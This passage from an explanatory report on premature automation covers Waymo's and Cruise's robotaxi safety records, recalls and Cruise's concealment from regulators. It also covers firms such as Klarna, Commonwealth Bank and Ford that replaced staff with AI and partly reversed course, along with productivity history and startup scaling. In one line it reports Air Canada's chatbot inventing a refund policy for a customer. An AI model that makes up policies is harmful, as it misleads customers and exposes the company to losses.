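The competition GM had in mind was mainly Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. Waymo started driving volunteers around the Phoenix suburbs in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. In San Francisco, its driverless cars first carried only employees, then people from a waiting list, and then, from June 2024, anyone. It opened to the public in Los Angeles that November and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It didn't start taking ordinary passengers on freeways until late 2025. Each step was a pilot for the next, because Waymo could stop or go back without abandoning the whole service.

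The contrast between Waymo and Cruise is easy to overstate. Both companies received the CPUC's permission on the same day in August 2023, when Waymo had about 250 cars in San Francisco and Cruise ran about 300 at night. Waymo was slower mainly in that it had moved more gradually before then and tried to enter fewer cities at once. It also had a very rich parent willing to pay for more than a decade of development.

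Waymo's researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, have published several comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. They count Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and human crashes from police records in the same areas, then divide both by miles driven. To make the comparison fairer, they restrict the human data to similar vehicles and streets. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report every crash to the police. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than this benchmark and a little over 50 percent fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. Over 56.7 million miles, to January 2025, it had about 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, though that estimate is based on only a few crashes.

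A study with the insurer Swiss Re instead counted claims against the driver's or company's liability insurance, which do not depend on the police and come closer to measuring fault. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Waymo took part in all of these studies, but the two methods rely on different records and agree closely, so its cars are very likely much safer than human drivers on ordinary city streets.

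Crash rates miss some kinds of dangerous driving, however. Waymo's recalls include these:

| Date | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hitting a pickup truck on tow | 444 |
| June 2024 | Hitting a utility pole | 672 |
| May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | More than 3,800 |
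| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

The school-bus figure comes from *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), the June 2026 figure from *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026), and the last figure from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). This kind of recall usually means a software update, and the cars can stay on the road.

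Some of the updates did not work. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA has since collected happened after that date. The agency opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, but it does not add to the crash rate unless the car hits someone.

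The freeway problem also recurred. After the June recall, three Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. In November the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* recounts. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. But the published comparisons mostly cover city streets, so they give little evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways.

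Waymo had sped up its expansion by then. Its recalls covered about 46 percent more cars in November 2026 than in December 2025, although two of its repairs failed between those dates.

### Too fast, or too secretive?

The argument that Cruise moved too fast starts with its software. The danger of driving on with someone under the car was easy to foresee, and Cruise had a fix within a month, which suggests that its engineers could have solved the problem before the crash if they had tested for it. Cruise also had clear warnings in August, and its leaders did not slow down much after the October crash either. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning a situation too rare for the designers to have planned for.

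But expanding more slowly would not by itself have prevented the crash. If a fault appears once in five million miles, a company that takes twice as long to drive those miles encounters it later, with the same harm. Extra time helps only if the company uses it to find faults through simulation or closed-track trials, or to choose a cautious default, such as keeping the car stopped whenever it may have hit a person.

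The argument that concealment led to the suspension rests on timing. The DMV knew on 3 October that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, but it did not suspend Cruise's permits until three weeks later, after it had learned about the dragging from someone else and accused Cruise of misleading it. The DMV's treatment of Waymo in 2026 also supports this argument, since it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep operating in cities. If Cruise had described the whole crash at once, it might have faced a similar partial restriction, though the DMV's order also cited the car's behaviour as a separate ground for suspension.

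The two explanations are connected, because the hurry to expand gave Cruise a reason to keep quiet. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. Executives spent that night worrying about headlines blaming their car for the first collision, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". A firm that needs its regulator's next approval risks a lot by volunteering bad news. The rush to expand therefore caused the fault in the car and much of the pressure to hide it, and one crash closed the whole service because of the concealment.

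Neither fully explains GM's decision in December 2024. GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash, and stopped when it faced further years of losses against a competitor that was already giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. It might have stopped even if Cruise had had a clean record.

### Whether delay costs lives

Supporters of fast deployment have a serious argument. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them means more deaths. In a 2017 modelling study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND found that releasing cars only 10 percent safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer, partly because the early cars would improve with use.

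Cruise had some evidence that its cars met the first standard. In September 2023 it published a study, conducted with university researchers, in which its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. But a million miles is too few to learn much about the rare, severe crashes that kill people. About 1.26 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would on average have caused 0.06 deaths over the five million miles Cruise had driven by October 2023. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have had a better than even chance of driving that far without killing anyone. To be 95 percent confident of matching the human death rate, a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death.

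By the same arithmetic, Cruise's haste could have prevented perhaps 14 injury crashes over those five million miles, even if its cars had never crashed, at the rate Kusano's group estimated for human drivers. The large safety gains in the RAND model come from millions of cars over decades. A year's delay matters greatly at that scale but very little for a fleet of 950, unless the early miles help bring about the larger fleet sooner. Cruise's miles probably delayed it, since the company's collapse left San Francisco with one driverless taxi service instead of two.

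## Companies that replaced staff with AI and rehired

A company that replaces office staff with AI software needs no fleet or warehouse, so it can make the change in weeks and undo it almost as quickly. Several companies have done both since 2024. The best-documented reversals are at Klarna, a Swedish lender that lets shoppers pay in instalments; Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender; and Ford. The companies described smaller reversals than the headlines did, and Klarna and Ford have since extended their use of AI.

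### Klarna's assistant

In February 2024, Klarna launched a customer-service assistant that used OpenAI's models to answer typed questions about payments, refunds and returns. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional account, reports that in the assistant's first month, it handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and rated the assistant as highly as human agents. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

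The satisfaction score was weaker evidence than it looked, because the assistant and the human agents probably answered different questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the help documents accurately and soon passed him to a person. Suppose customers rate human agents 90 out of 100 on simple questions and 70 on disputes, and rate the assistant 85 and 35. If simple questions make up half of the human agents' chats and 90% of the assistant's, both average 80, although the assistant is worse at both kinds of question.

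Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year, and its staff fell from 5,000 to 3,800. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Four months later he admitted that Klarna had "probably over indexed" on cutting costs (Reuters, 2025, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*).

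Klarna's rehiring amounted to two freelance agents in a trial, and the company still didn't replace employees who left. It said the pair were an "addition, not a rehire or reversal" and that it had never removed human support, according to City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*. The figure of 700 agents also measured workload, not dismissals. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna outsourced its human support to a few thousand agents, so any job losses in customer service would have fallen mainly on contractors' staff.

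Klarna's accounts also cast some doubt on the savings. The newsletter Fintech Takes found in Klarna's share-sale documents that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The cost fell by 16 percent in the year before the assistant arrived and by 15 percent in the year it started work. Klarna was already saving money by other means, though a second large cut might have been harder without the assistant.

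By November 2025, Klarna estimated that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier, while revenue grew by 27 percent. Service spending was still falling relative to revenue, but Klarna was no longer reducing the total.

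### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It attributed 45 of them to a new voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot, which was meant to handle simple queries, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the workplace relations tribunal, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

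The bank gave in that August. It told HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

Even the bank's own figure was poor support for the cuts. Spread over 45 people working 38-hour weeks, 2,000 calls a week would have left each person about 51 minutes per call. If a call and its paperwork took ten minutes, the bot would have freed about nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, but then it was dismissing staff based on a forecast.

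Less is known about how well the bot worked. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026) attributes the rise in calls to the bot, but the bank's statement does not, and calls can rise for many other reasons. The bank admitted that it had misjudged how many staff it needed. Its apology did not mention withdrawing the bot.

### Ford's veteran engineers

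Ford's case is the most misreported. In June 2026, Ford told reporters that it had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) gives that June as the date when Ford, having let its veteran engineers go, put 350 of them back on quality work. That date is hard to reconcile with Ford's claim that the engineers helped it to top a quality ranking published on 25 June. The ranking covers problems that owners report in their first 90 days, so Ford must have built the cars months earlier.

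"Rehired" is also only partly right, because some of the engineers had worked for Ford before but others came from suppliers. Ford (2026) put the number at roughly 300. In a later statement, reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent".

Ford has not said that it dismissed engineers because of AI. Charles Poon, its vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, was vague about why veteran engineers had left, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but other Detroit car makers were also cutting office staff in those years.

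Ford admitted relying too much on its tools. Poon said the company had mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements into AI would be enough to produce a high-quality product. He cited no trial that had supported this assumption. The tools lacked what experienced engineers know about how designs fail, much of which nobody had written down. The builders of XCON had run into the same problem with their specialists in 1979.

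The veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Ford also kept the automation on its assembly lines. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford's AI vision system uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alerts a worker when something is wrong.

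Ford's results since then are good, but hard to credit to the engineers alone. The company rose from tenth to first among mass-market brands in a year, and its owners reported 152 problems per 100 cars, 41 fewer than before. But JD Power (2026), which runs the survey, found that quality had improved across the industry. Ford itself credits much of its gain to better infotainment software, and it had also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, manufacturing and supply. However, it had issued 51 recalls by late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, called recalls a lagging indicator and expected fewer on newer cars.

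IBM is a weaker example of a reversal, though it also appears on lists of them. Its AI assistant answers 94 percent of HR questions without a person. In February 2026 the company announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States, but hiring more beginners across the company is different from restoring the HR jobs that the assistant had taken over.

### How many companies rehired?

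Surveys give a broader picture than three companies can, but the companies that paid for them had a commercial interest in the subject. SHL, which published its poll in October 2026, sells tools for assessing staff. Robert Half, a staffing firm, earns money when employers hire, and Orgvue sells workforce planning. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog post, describes how SHL's poll worked, and TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) summarises several of the others.

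| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SHL, June–July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults: 1,029 in the US, 1,007 in the UK | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back |
| Robert Half, 2026 | 2,000 hiring managers | 32% of US managers who had cut a job mainly because of AI later refilled it or a similar one |
| Orgvue, 2025 | Business leaders | 39% had laid off staff because of AI; 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions |
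| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer-service leaders | 20% had cut staff while adopting AI |

The widely repeated claim that a third of employers have rehired comes from Robert Half, which found that 32 percent of managers who had cut a job because of AI had refilled at least one when they answered. Illingworth wrongly presents this as a share of all American hiring managers. The figure counts a manager who refilled one of twenty jobs the same as one who refilled all twenty, so it does not mean that a third of the jobs came back.

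SHL's 19 percent cannot be right as a count of workers. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so employers would have had to replace some 30 million with AI and then ask them back. TechSpot puts the layoffs blamed on generative AI over the year to June 2026 at hundreds of thousands. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced. Others may have answered carelessly, which distorts a poll badly when the true figure is small. If 1 percent of workers have had an experience and one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, the poll will show about 6 percent. The 5 percent margin of error CNBC gave for the American figures covers only chance variation in who was asked.

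The polls are more useful for learning what people think went wrong. About 40 percent of Robert Half's managers said that AI could not replace knowledge of the organisation, and 38 percent had underestimated how much its work would need checking. Among workers in SHL's poll whose employers had asked them back, 51 percent wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 percent wanted assurances about future security, and 8 percent would refuse to return on any terms. These are opinions, but they suggest that rehiring workers costs more than their original wages.

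None of these results includes a comparison with ordinary layoffs, after which companies also refill some jobs. The lack of a comparison also weakens Gill's finding about abandoned expert systems. Employment records don't rely on memory, and one set cited by TechSpot, covering 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, shows a steady rise in rehiring. But it counts people who came back for any reason. The most alarming figures, such as Forrester's estimate that employers will quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, are predictions.

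### Automation continued anyway

Klarna and Ford kept automating after admitting mistakes. Six months after Siemiatkowski complained of lower quality, Klarna's assistant was doing more work than at the start of 2025, and Ford was still adding AI vision systems to its plants in 2026. Oracle, Meta and Intuit all announced AI-related layoffs in the first half of 2026, according to The American Bazaar. They were also moving money into AI, so they may have cut some of the jobs to pay for it rather than because AI could do the work.

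Companies can also reduce their staff without layoffs, as Klarna did by not replacing people who left. A company that does this has nobody to rehire, so surveys about layoffs and regrets miss some of the automation that went smoothly. These surveys can show many reversals while the number of jobs keeps falling.

### When a failed deployment becomes a good one

A customer-service bot does not have to be perfect to save money. It has to succeed often enough to pay for its failures. Let *h* be the cost of a call that a person handles, *b* the cost of trying the bot first, and *r* the extra damage from a failed attempt, such as a repeated call or a lost customer. After a failure the company pays for the person as well as the damage, so the bot breaks even when

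share of calls it resolves = 1 − (*h* − *b*) ÷ (*h* + *r*)

Suppose a person costs $5 a call and the bot 50 cents.

| Extra cost of a failed call | Share the bot must resolve to break even |
|---|---|
| $2 (a trained person takes over at once) | 36% |
| $10 (the customer waits and calls again) | 70% |
| $40 (the bot mishandles a dispute) | 90% |
| $880 | 99.5% |

According to Ivanova, the last figure is what Air Canada had to pay a customer after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Few failures cost that much, but the case shows why a bot ready to give out opening hours may be far from ready to promise refunds.

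If each call a bot fails to resolve costs an extra $10, a bot that resolves 60 percent of calls averages $6.50 a call, which is more than having people answer everything. If a new model raises the share to 85 percent, the average falls to $2.75. A deployment that lost money in 2024 can therefore work in 2026, and the company may need only to connect a newer model to its existing software. GM could not improve its robots this way. Klarna may be an example, since its assistant went from doing the work of 700 agents to that of 853, but Klarna was also growing quickly, and the same assistant would have done more work because more customers asked questions.

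Dismissing staff raises the share of calls a bot must resolve to break even, because fewer people are left to take over the calls it can't handle. A bot that resolves 60 percent of calls saves money if a person takes over the rest at once, but loses money if those customers have to queue. Commonwealth Bank's team leaders were already answering phones when it tried to cut 45 more jobs, so the cuts would have raised the share its bot had to resolve.

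Because AI capabilities keep changing, automation can only be called premature for a particular task, at a particular date, in a company with a certain capacity to deal with failures. Evidence about AI projects also goes out of date. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, published in 2025, only one AI project in four had delivered the promised return. Those projects ran on models that are now at least two generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what a company would achieve by starting the same project today.

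Later progress does not make the early decision a good one. A company that dismissed staff in 2024 because it expected the models of 2026 had two years of bad service, and the customers who left may not return. A small trial would have let it keep its staff and switch when the model was ready.

A moving line can also excuse almost any failure, since a manager can always say that the next model would have worked. That claim is testable only if the manager states beforehand which tasks the model must handle, how often it must succeed and at what cost. Some of what a company lacks also gets harder to obtain with time. A better model may need less guidance from Ford's veterans, but it cannot learn from an engineer who retired without passing on what she knew.

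## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The five cases range from welding robots in the early 1980s to chatbots in 2025, and the stakes range from the jobs of 45 people to tens of billions of dollars. In the table, "unproved" means the company had no good evidence on the point when it committed itself.

| Case | What the company committed | What was unproved | Missing complement | Who bore the loss | How reversible |
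|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Billions of dollars for robot factories | That hundreds of new machines could run one line | Staff able to fix the machines, a common data standard, trust between managers and workers | Shareholders, workers, robot suppliers | Hard in finished plants; GM could cancel later projects, and did |
| Expert-system companies | Investors' money and, at Symbolics, a special computer | That ordinary businesses would buy after the early trials | People to write and maintain rules; access to company data | Investors, staff, customers who dropped their systems | Fairly easy for software firms; hard for computer makers |
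| Webvan | Warehouses at about $35 million each | That a warehouse could cover its costs | Drivers at busy times, though the bigger shortage was of customers | Investors, staff | Hard once built; the construction contract let Webvan stop |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion and a fleet on public streets | That the cars would act safely after a rare collision | Tests for rare events; full reports to regulators | GM, staff, an injured pedestrian | Cruise could ground the fleet in a day but could not undo the injury |
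| Firms that replaced staff with AI | Jobs and hiring | That the software could do the work, or that the workload had fallen | Staff to take over failed cases; unwritten know-how | Employees, contractors, customers | Fairly easy, but harder once experienced people had gone |

### Which causes recur

In all five cases, companies had evidence about a smaller or easier job than the one they took on. GM knew that robots could weld. The expert-system vendors had sold copies of their software to research departments. Webvan had rising orders but no warehouse that covered its costs. Cruise had a good record on ordinary collisions, but that is weak evidence about rare ones. Commonwealth Bank counted fewer calls, but the drop was far too small to make 45 workers unnecessary.

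Several of the ventures could have had better evidence if they had waited a short time. Webvan, for example, could have waited for the results of the test of its first warehouse. The expert-system vendors are the exception, because no quick test could have shown whether ordinary businesses would keep buying.

Unwritten know-how was a problem at GM, DEC and Ford, but it matters much less for Webvan and Cruise.

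The other popular explanations fit fewer of the cases. Webvan and the tool vendors failed because they had too few customers, but Klarna had millions of conversations to handle. Machines malfunctioned at Hamtramck and in San Francisco, whereas Webvan's warehouse worked but was mostly idle. GM and Webvan rushed because they feared competitors, but nothing on record suggests that such fear drove Commonwealth Bank's job cuts. High fixed costs don't explain every case either, because the companies that replaced staff with software had hardly any. Fixed costs seem to affect how much a company loses from a mistake more than whether it makes one.

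All the failed companies committed to more than their evidence supported, but successful companies do this too, because nobody can prove in advance that a large factory will be profitable. To blame the failures on early commitment, one needs to know why the missing pieces take so long to arrive and whether companies that commit early fail more often than others.

### Electric motors and the long wait for new factories

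The standard example of a late complement is the electric factory. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!), which discusses a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

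A steam-powered factory had a central engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they usually kept the shafts and used each motor to turn a section for a group of machines. This "group drive" left the factory much as it was. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a company could put up a lighter, single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others.

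Unit drive was therefore most profitable in a new building, and most owners already had a building that worked. Suppose an old steam mill costs $100 a day to run and an electric one costs $70, plus $50 a day to pay for the new mill. Switching loses the owner $20 a day. Once the old mill wears out, a new steam mill would add $40 a day to the cost of steam, and the electric mill is cheaper, at $120 a day against $140. David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to this problem, so much of the delay was sensible.

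The change was fast when it came. Total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. A few lucky inventions are unlikely to have caused such a broad surge.

The surge had other causes besides electricity. Power from large central stations became much cheaper after the mid-1910s, partly because political changes let utilities build regional networks. The end of mass immigration from Europe also made labour scarce, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers new reasons to save labour and keep reliable workers. David and Wright argue that electrification and the new labour market reinforced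 each other, which makes it impossible to say how much of the surge better factory design alone would have produced.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turn this history into a general model. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or AI, requires a company to redesign its work, train people and develop new products. These investments cost money at once but mostly appear in no balance sheet. Economists measure productivity growth as whatever growth in output the inputs do not explain:

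productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose 100 workers make goods worth $10 million a year. For two years the company moves ten of them to redesigning the work and training their colleagues, so the other 90 make $9 million a year. The company still employs 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. But the ten have produced a better process, which cost $2 million in lost output, and the accounts omit it. In the third year all 100 return to making goods, and the new process raises output to $12 million. Measured productivity jumps by a third, which exaggerates that year's progress because the company is using an asset it built earlier. Over time, the measurement error first dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

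Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a dollar of computer equipment goes with much more than a dollar of extra market value, they attribute most of the surplus to the training and reorganisation that accompanied the equipment. They calculated that adjusting for the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017.

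The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. Investors valued Webvan at billions of dollars in 1999, so applying the method then would have implied that the company had an enormous stock of hidden know-how. One company hardly affects an estimate drawn from many, but a boom across a whole industry could distort it.

Part of the early dip is also a real loss. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to track AI use in tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, using surveys covering 2017 and 2021. Plants one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had 1.33 percent lower productivity. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44 percent, but that estimate applies to plants whose decision to use AI depended on whether they had AI expertise, and they do not treat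 it as typical. AI-using plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, all signs of disruption on the factory floor.

Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of that loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well for them, such as the structured methods associated with lean production. This fits GM's experience better than the explanation that old companies simply have old machines.

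The recovery figures cover plants that survived, though, so they reveal little about plants that the dip helped to close. They also concern AI from before the current chatbots, when it was still uncommon. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8 percent of some 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021.

A company in the early dip of a J-curve, still building complements, can have the same accounts as one that is wasting money. GM's executives could have called 1985 an investment phase. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) rightly cautions that weak early performance alone is no reason to assume later gains. A better sign is whether the company is reorganising its work. At GM's Trenton plant, workers filled in quality charts that nobody read, so there was no hidden asset to produce gains later.

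Pressure can also slow the complements down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered a doubling of productivity with AI. It cites earlier research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers raise expectations without giving staff time to learn and so undermine the gains they want.

### Do startups that grow early fail more often?

Electrification explains why haste can be expensive, but it does not show how often hasty companies fail. Premature scaling is also hard to define. Startup Genome's *A Deep Dive Into The Anatomy Of Premature Scaling*, a consultancy's post, lists Webvan among the companies that grew too soon, along with "most startups that don't find product market fit", which makes premature growth almost synonymous with failure.

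*When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) avoids this by using a date that is set before anyone knows the outcome. It treats a startup's first job posting for a manager or salesperson as the start of scaling. The data covered 6.3 million job postings by more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Ready to Scale Your Startup?*.

On average, startups began to scale after four years. Those that began within six to 12 months of their founding were 20 to 40 percent more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This is a relative increase. If 10 percent of the startups that waited longer failed over some period, 12 to 14 percent of the early scalers would fail, so most of them could still survive.

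Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers were more likely to reach a successful exit (a sale of the company or a stock market listing). The increase in failures was especially large among platform companies, which connect buyers with sellers and are usually cited to justify growing fast. Early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions of a product. Lee and Kim conclude that committing early cuts short the learning that would have revealed a bad idea.

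That explanation is plausible, but the study shows only an association. Weak founders may hire salespeople too soon and also run their companies badly in other ways, and a struggling startup may advertise for salespeople because it is struggling. Job advertisements also miss anyone a founder hires through friends. The finding about exits doesn't rule out a few enormous successes, because a count of exits treats a modest sale and a company like Facebook alike. An investor with shares in fifty startups may reasonably prefer a higher failure rate with a small chance of an enormous success, while the founder and staff of each startup have only that company.

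Failing early is not always bad, since some quick failures result from learning. *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, a study of high-technology startups, found that among those using A/B tests, younger ones failed faster and older ones were more likely to scale. The startups that scaled early in Lee and Kim's study tested less, so learning probably explains few of their failures.

The Foster School of Business' *Startups Best Off Building Business, Not Chasing Buzz* describes a startup it calls "StyleStar," which shipped clothes chosen by stylists and algorithms. StyleStar is an example of the patient approach. It avoided paid advertising, put customers on waiting lists, and experimented until it understood the revenue and cost of a single order.

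The study does not measure automation. Hiring a salesperson usually involves none, and startups can reverse that decision more easily than GM could reverse its investment in robots. The study supports the narrower claim that committing before testing is risky even when the commitment is small.

### One team, two AI projects

Comparing projects within one company removes many of the differences between firms. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) follows a team of AI developers at a large fashion company, called Weave in the paper, from October 2019 to December 2023. The same developers used the same methods on two projects. Staff across the company adopted the first tool, while senior managers stopped work on the second after long experimentation.

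The first project ran from May 2020 to May 2022 and was meant to help decide how to allocate about 5,000 products among some 180 stores. Ten specialists, called allocators, made these decisions. They all reported to one manager, who told them to offer the developers time for interviews. They used the same software platform and worked in similar ways. Allocation was the core of their job, so they kept asking about the tool and suggesting improvements.

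The second project, from July 2021, was to help stores schedule their staff. About 180 store managers made the schedules, under 36 district managers and several more layers of management. The developers' first contacts, in the finance department, tracked the stores' payroll costs but couldn't explain the scheduling decisions or order anyone to help. The developers picked nine store managers to interview and reached five. On one visit to Los Angeles they waited half an hour and saw only an assistant manager. Scheduling was a small part of a store manager's day, each store did it differently, and the accounts conflicted.

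Narayanan and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to three features of the work: whether it was clear who was in charge, whether the task was central to the experts' jobs, and whether the experts all did it the same way. Inexperience cannot explain the failure, since the developers had already learned from the allocators. However, the projects overlapped by ten months, which may have divided the developers' attention.

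With only two projects, nobody can separate the effects of the three features, because all three favored the same project. Scheduling may also be harder for software than allocation, whoever the experts are. And the first project succeeded in the sense that people used the tool, which doesn't show that it raised profits. The account is still persuasive, partly because Schlumberger's expert-system project had met the same obstacle decades earlier.

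Weave also handled its failure well by stopping while the tool was still an experiment. A company that had already cut its store managers' hours in anticipation would have had to restore them. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025), the researchers suggest that the team could have narrowed the project to the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores. The team would then have had fewer people to find and fewer ways of working to reconcile.

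### Early automation that paid

Ford's Highland Park factory near Detroit is a strong counterexample to the idea that heavy early investment is a mistake. According to David and Wright, the assembly line reached its full form there just before the First World War. Ford tried a moving line on one component in the spring of 1913 and on the whole chassis that autumn. Within months, the moving line cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from over 12 hours to about an hour and a half. Transport equipment was the only major industry group whose productivity growth did not speed up in the 1920s, because it had already made exceptional gains in the previous decade.

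Ford moved fast, converting its factory to the assembly line in about a year. But it had been selling one model, the Model T, since 1908 and had more buyers than cars. It also soon learned that the line needed a stable workforce, which it lacked. Workers hated the line and left in huge numbers, so in January 1914 Ford roughly doubled their pay to $5 a day.

XCON is a different sort of success, because DEC started using it when it was clearly not ready. But the factory staff caught its mistakes, which wasted only some time and spare parts, and their reports helped the programmers improve it. Cruise's software made far fewer mistakes, but when it misjudged a collision, nobody could stop the car.

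Amazon later succeeded with an idea close to Webvan's. Mick Mountz, who had worked at Webvan, founded Kiva Systems in 2003 to make small robots that carry shelves to warehouse workers. Amazon bought the company for $775 million in 2012, when few warehouses used such robots, and had more than a million robots by 2025. Amazon already had enough orders to use them. It could also add robots a few at a time and move them between buildings, while Webvan had to pay for a complete warehouse before the first delivery.

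Ford, Amazon and DEC were chosen because they succeeded, and other companies with the same advantages may have failed. Still, their success makes it hard to blame the failures on ambition or on being first. Ford and Amazon had customers before they had the machines, and DEC could easily catch its system's mistakes while people learned to correct them. Webvan had no such customers, Hamtramck had too few people who could find the faults, and Commonwealth Bank tried to dismiss some of the staff who would have answered the calls its bot could not handle.

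## What the failures did to later investment

After the expert-system companies declined, governments and investors in the United States neglected AI for about two decades. Webvan's collapse made online groceries unfashionable too, but several people who had worked for it or invested in it later built successful businesses in the same field.

### The AI winter

AI had grown largely on public money, and most of the federal share came from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The whole field could therefore suffer badly if that one agency lost interest.

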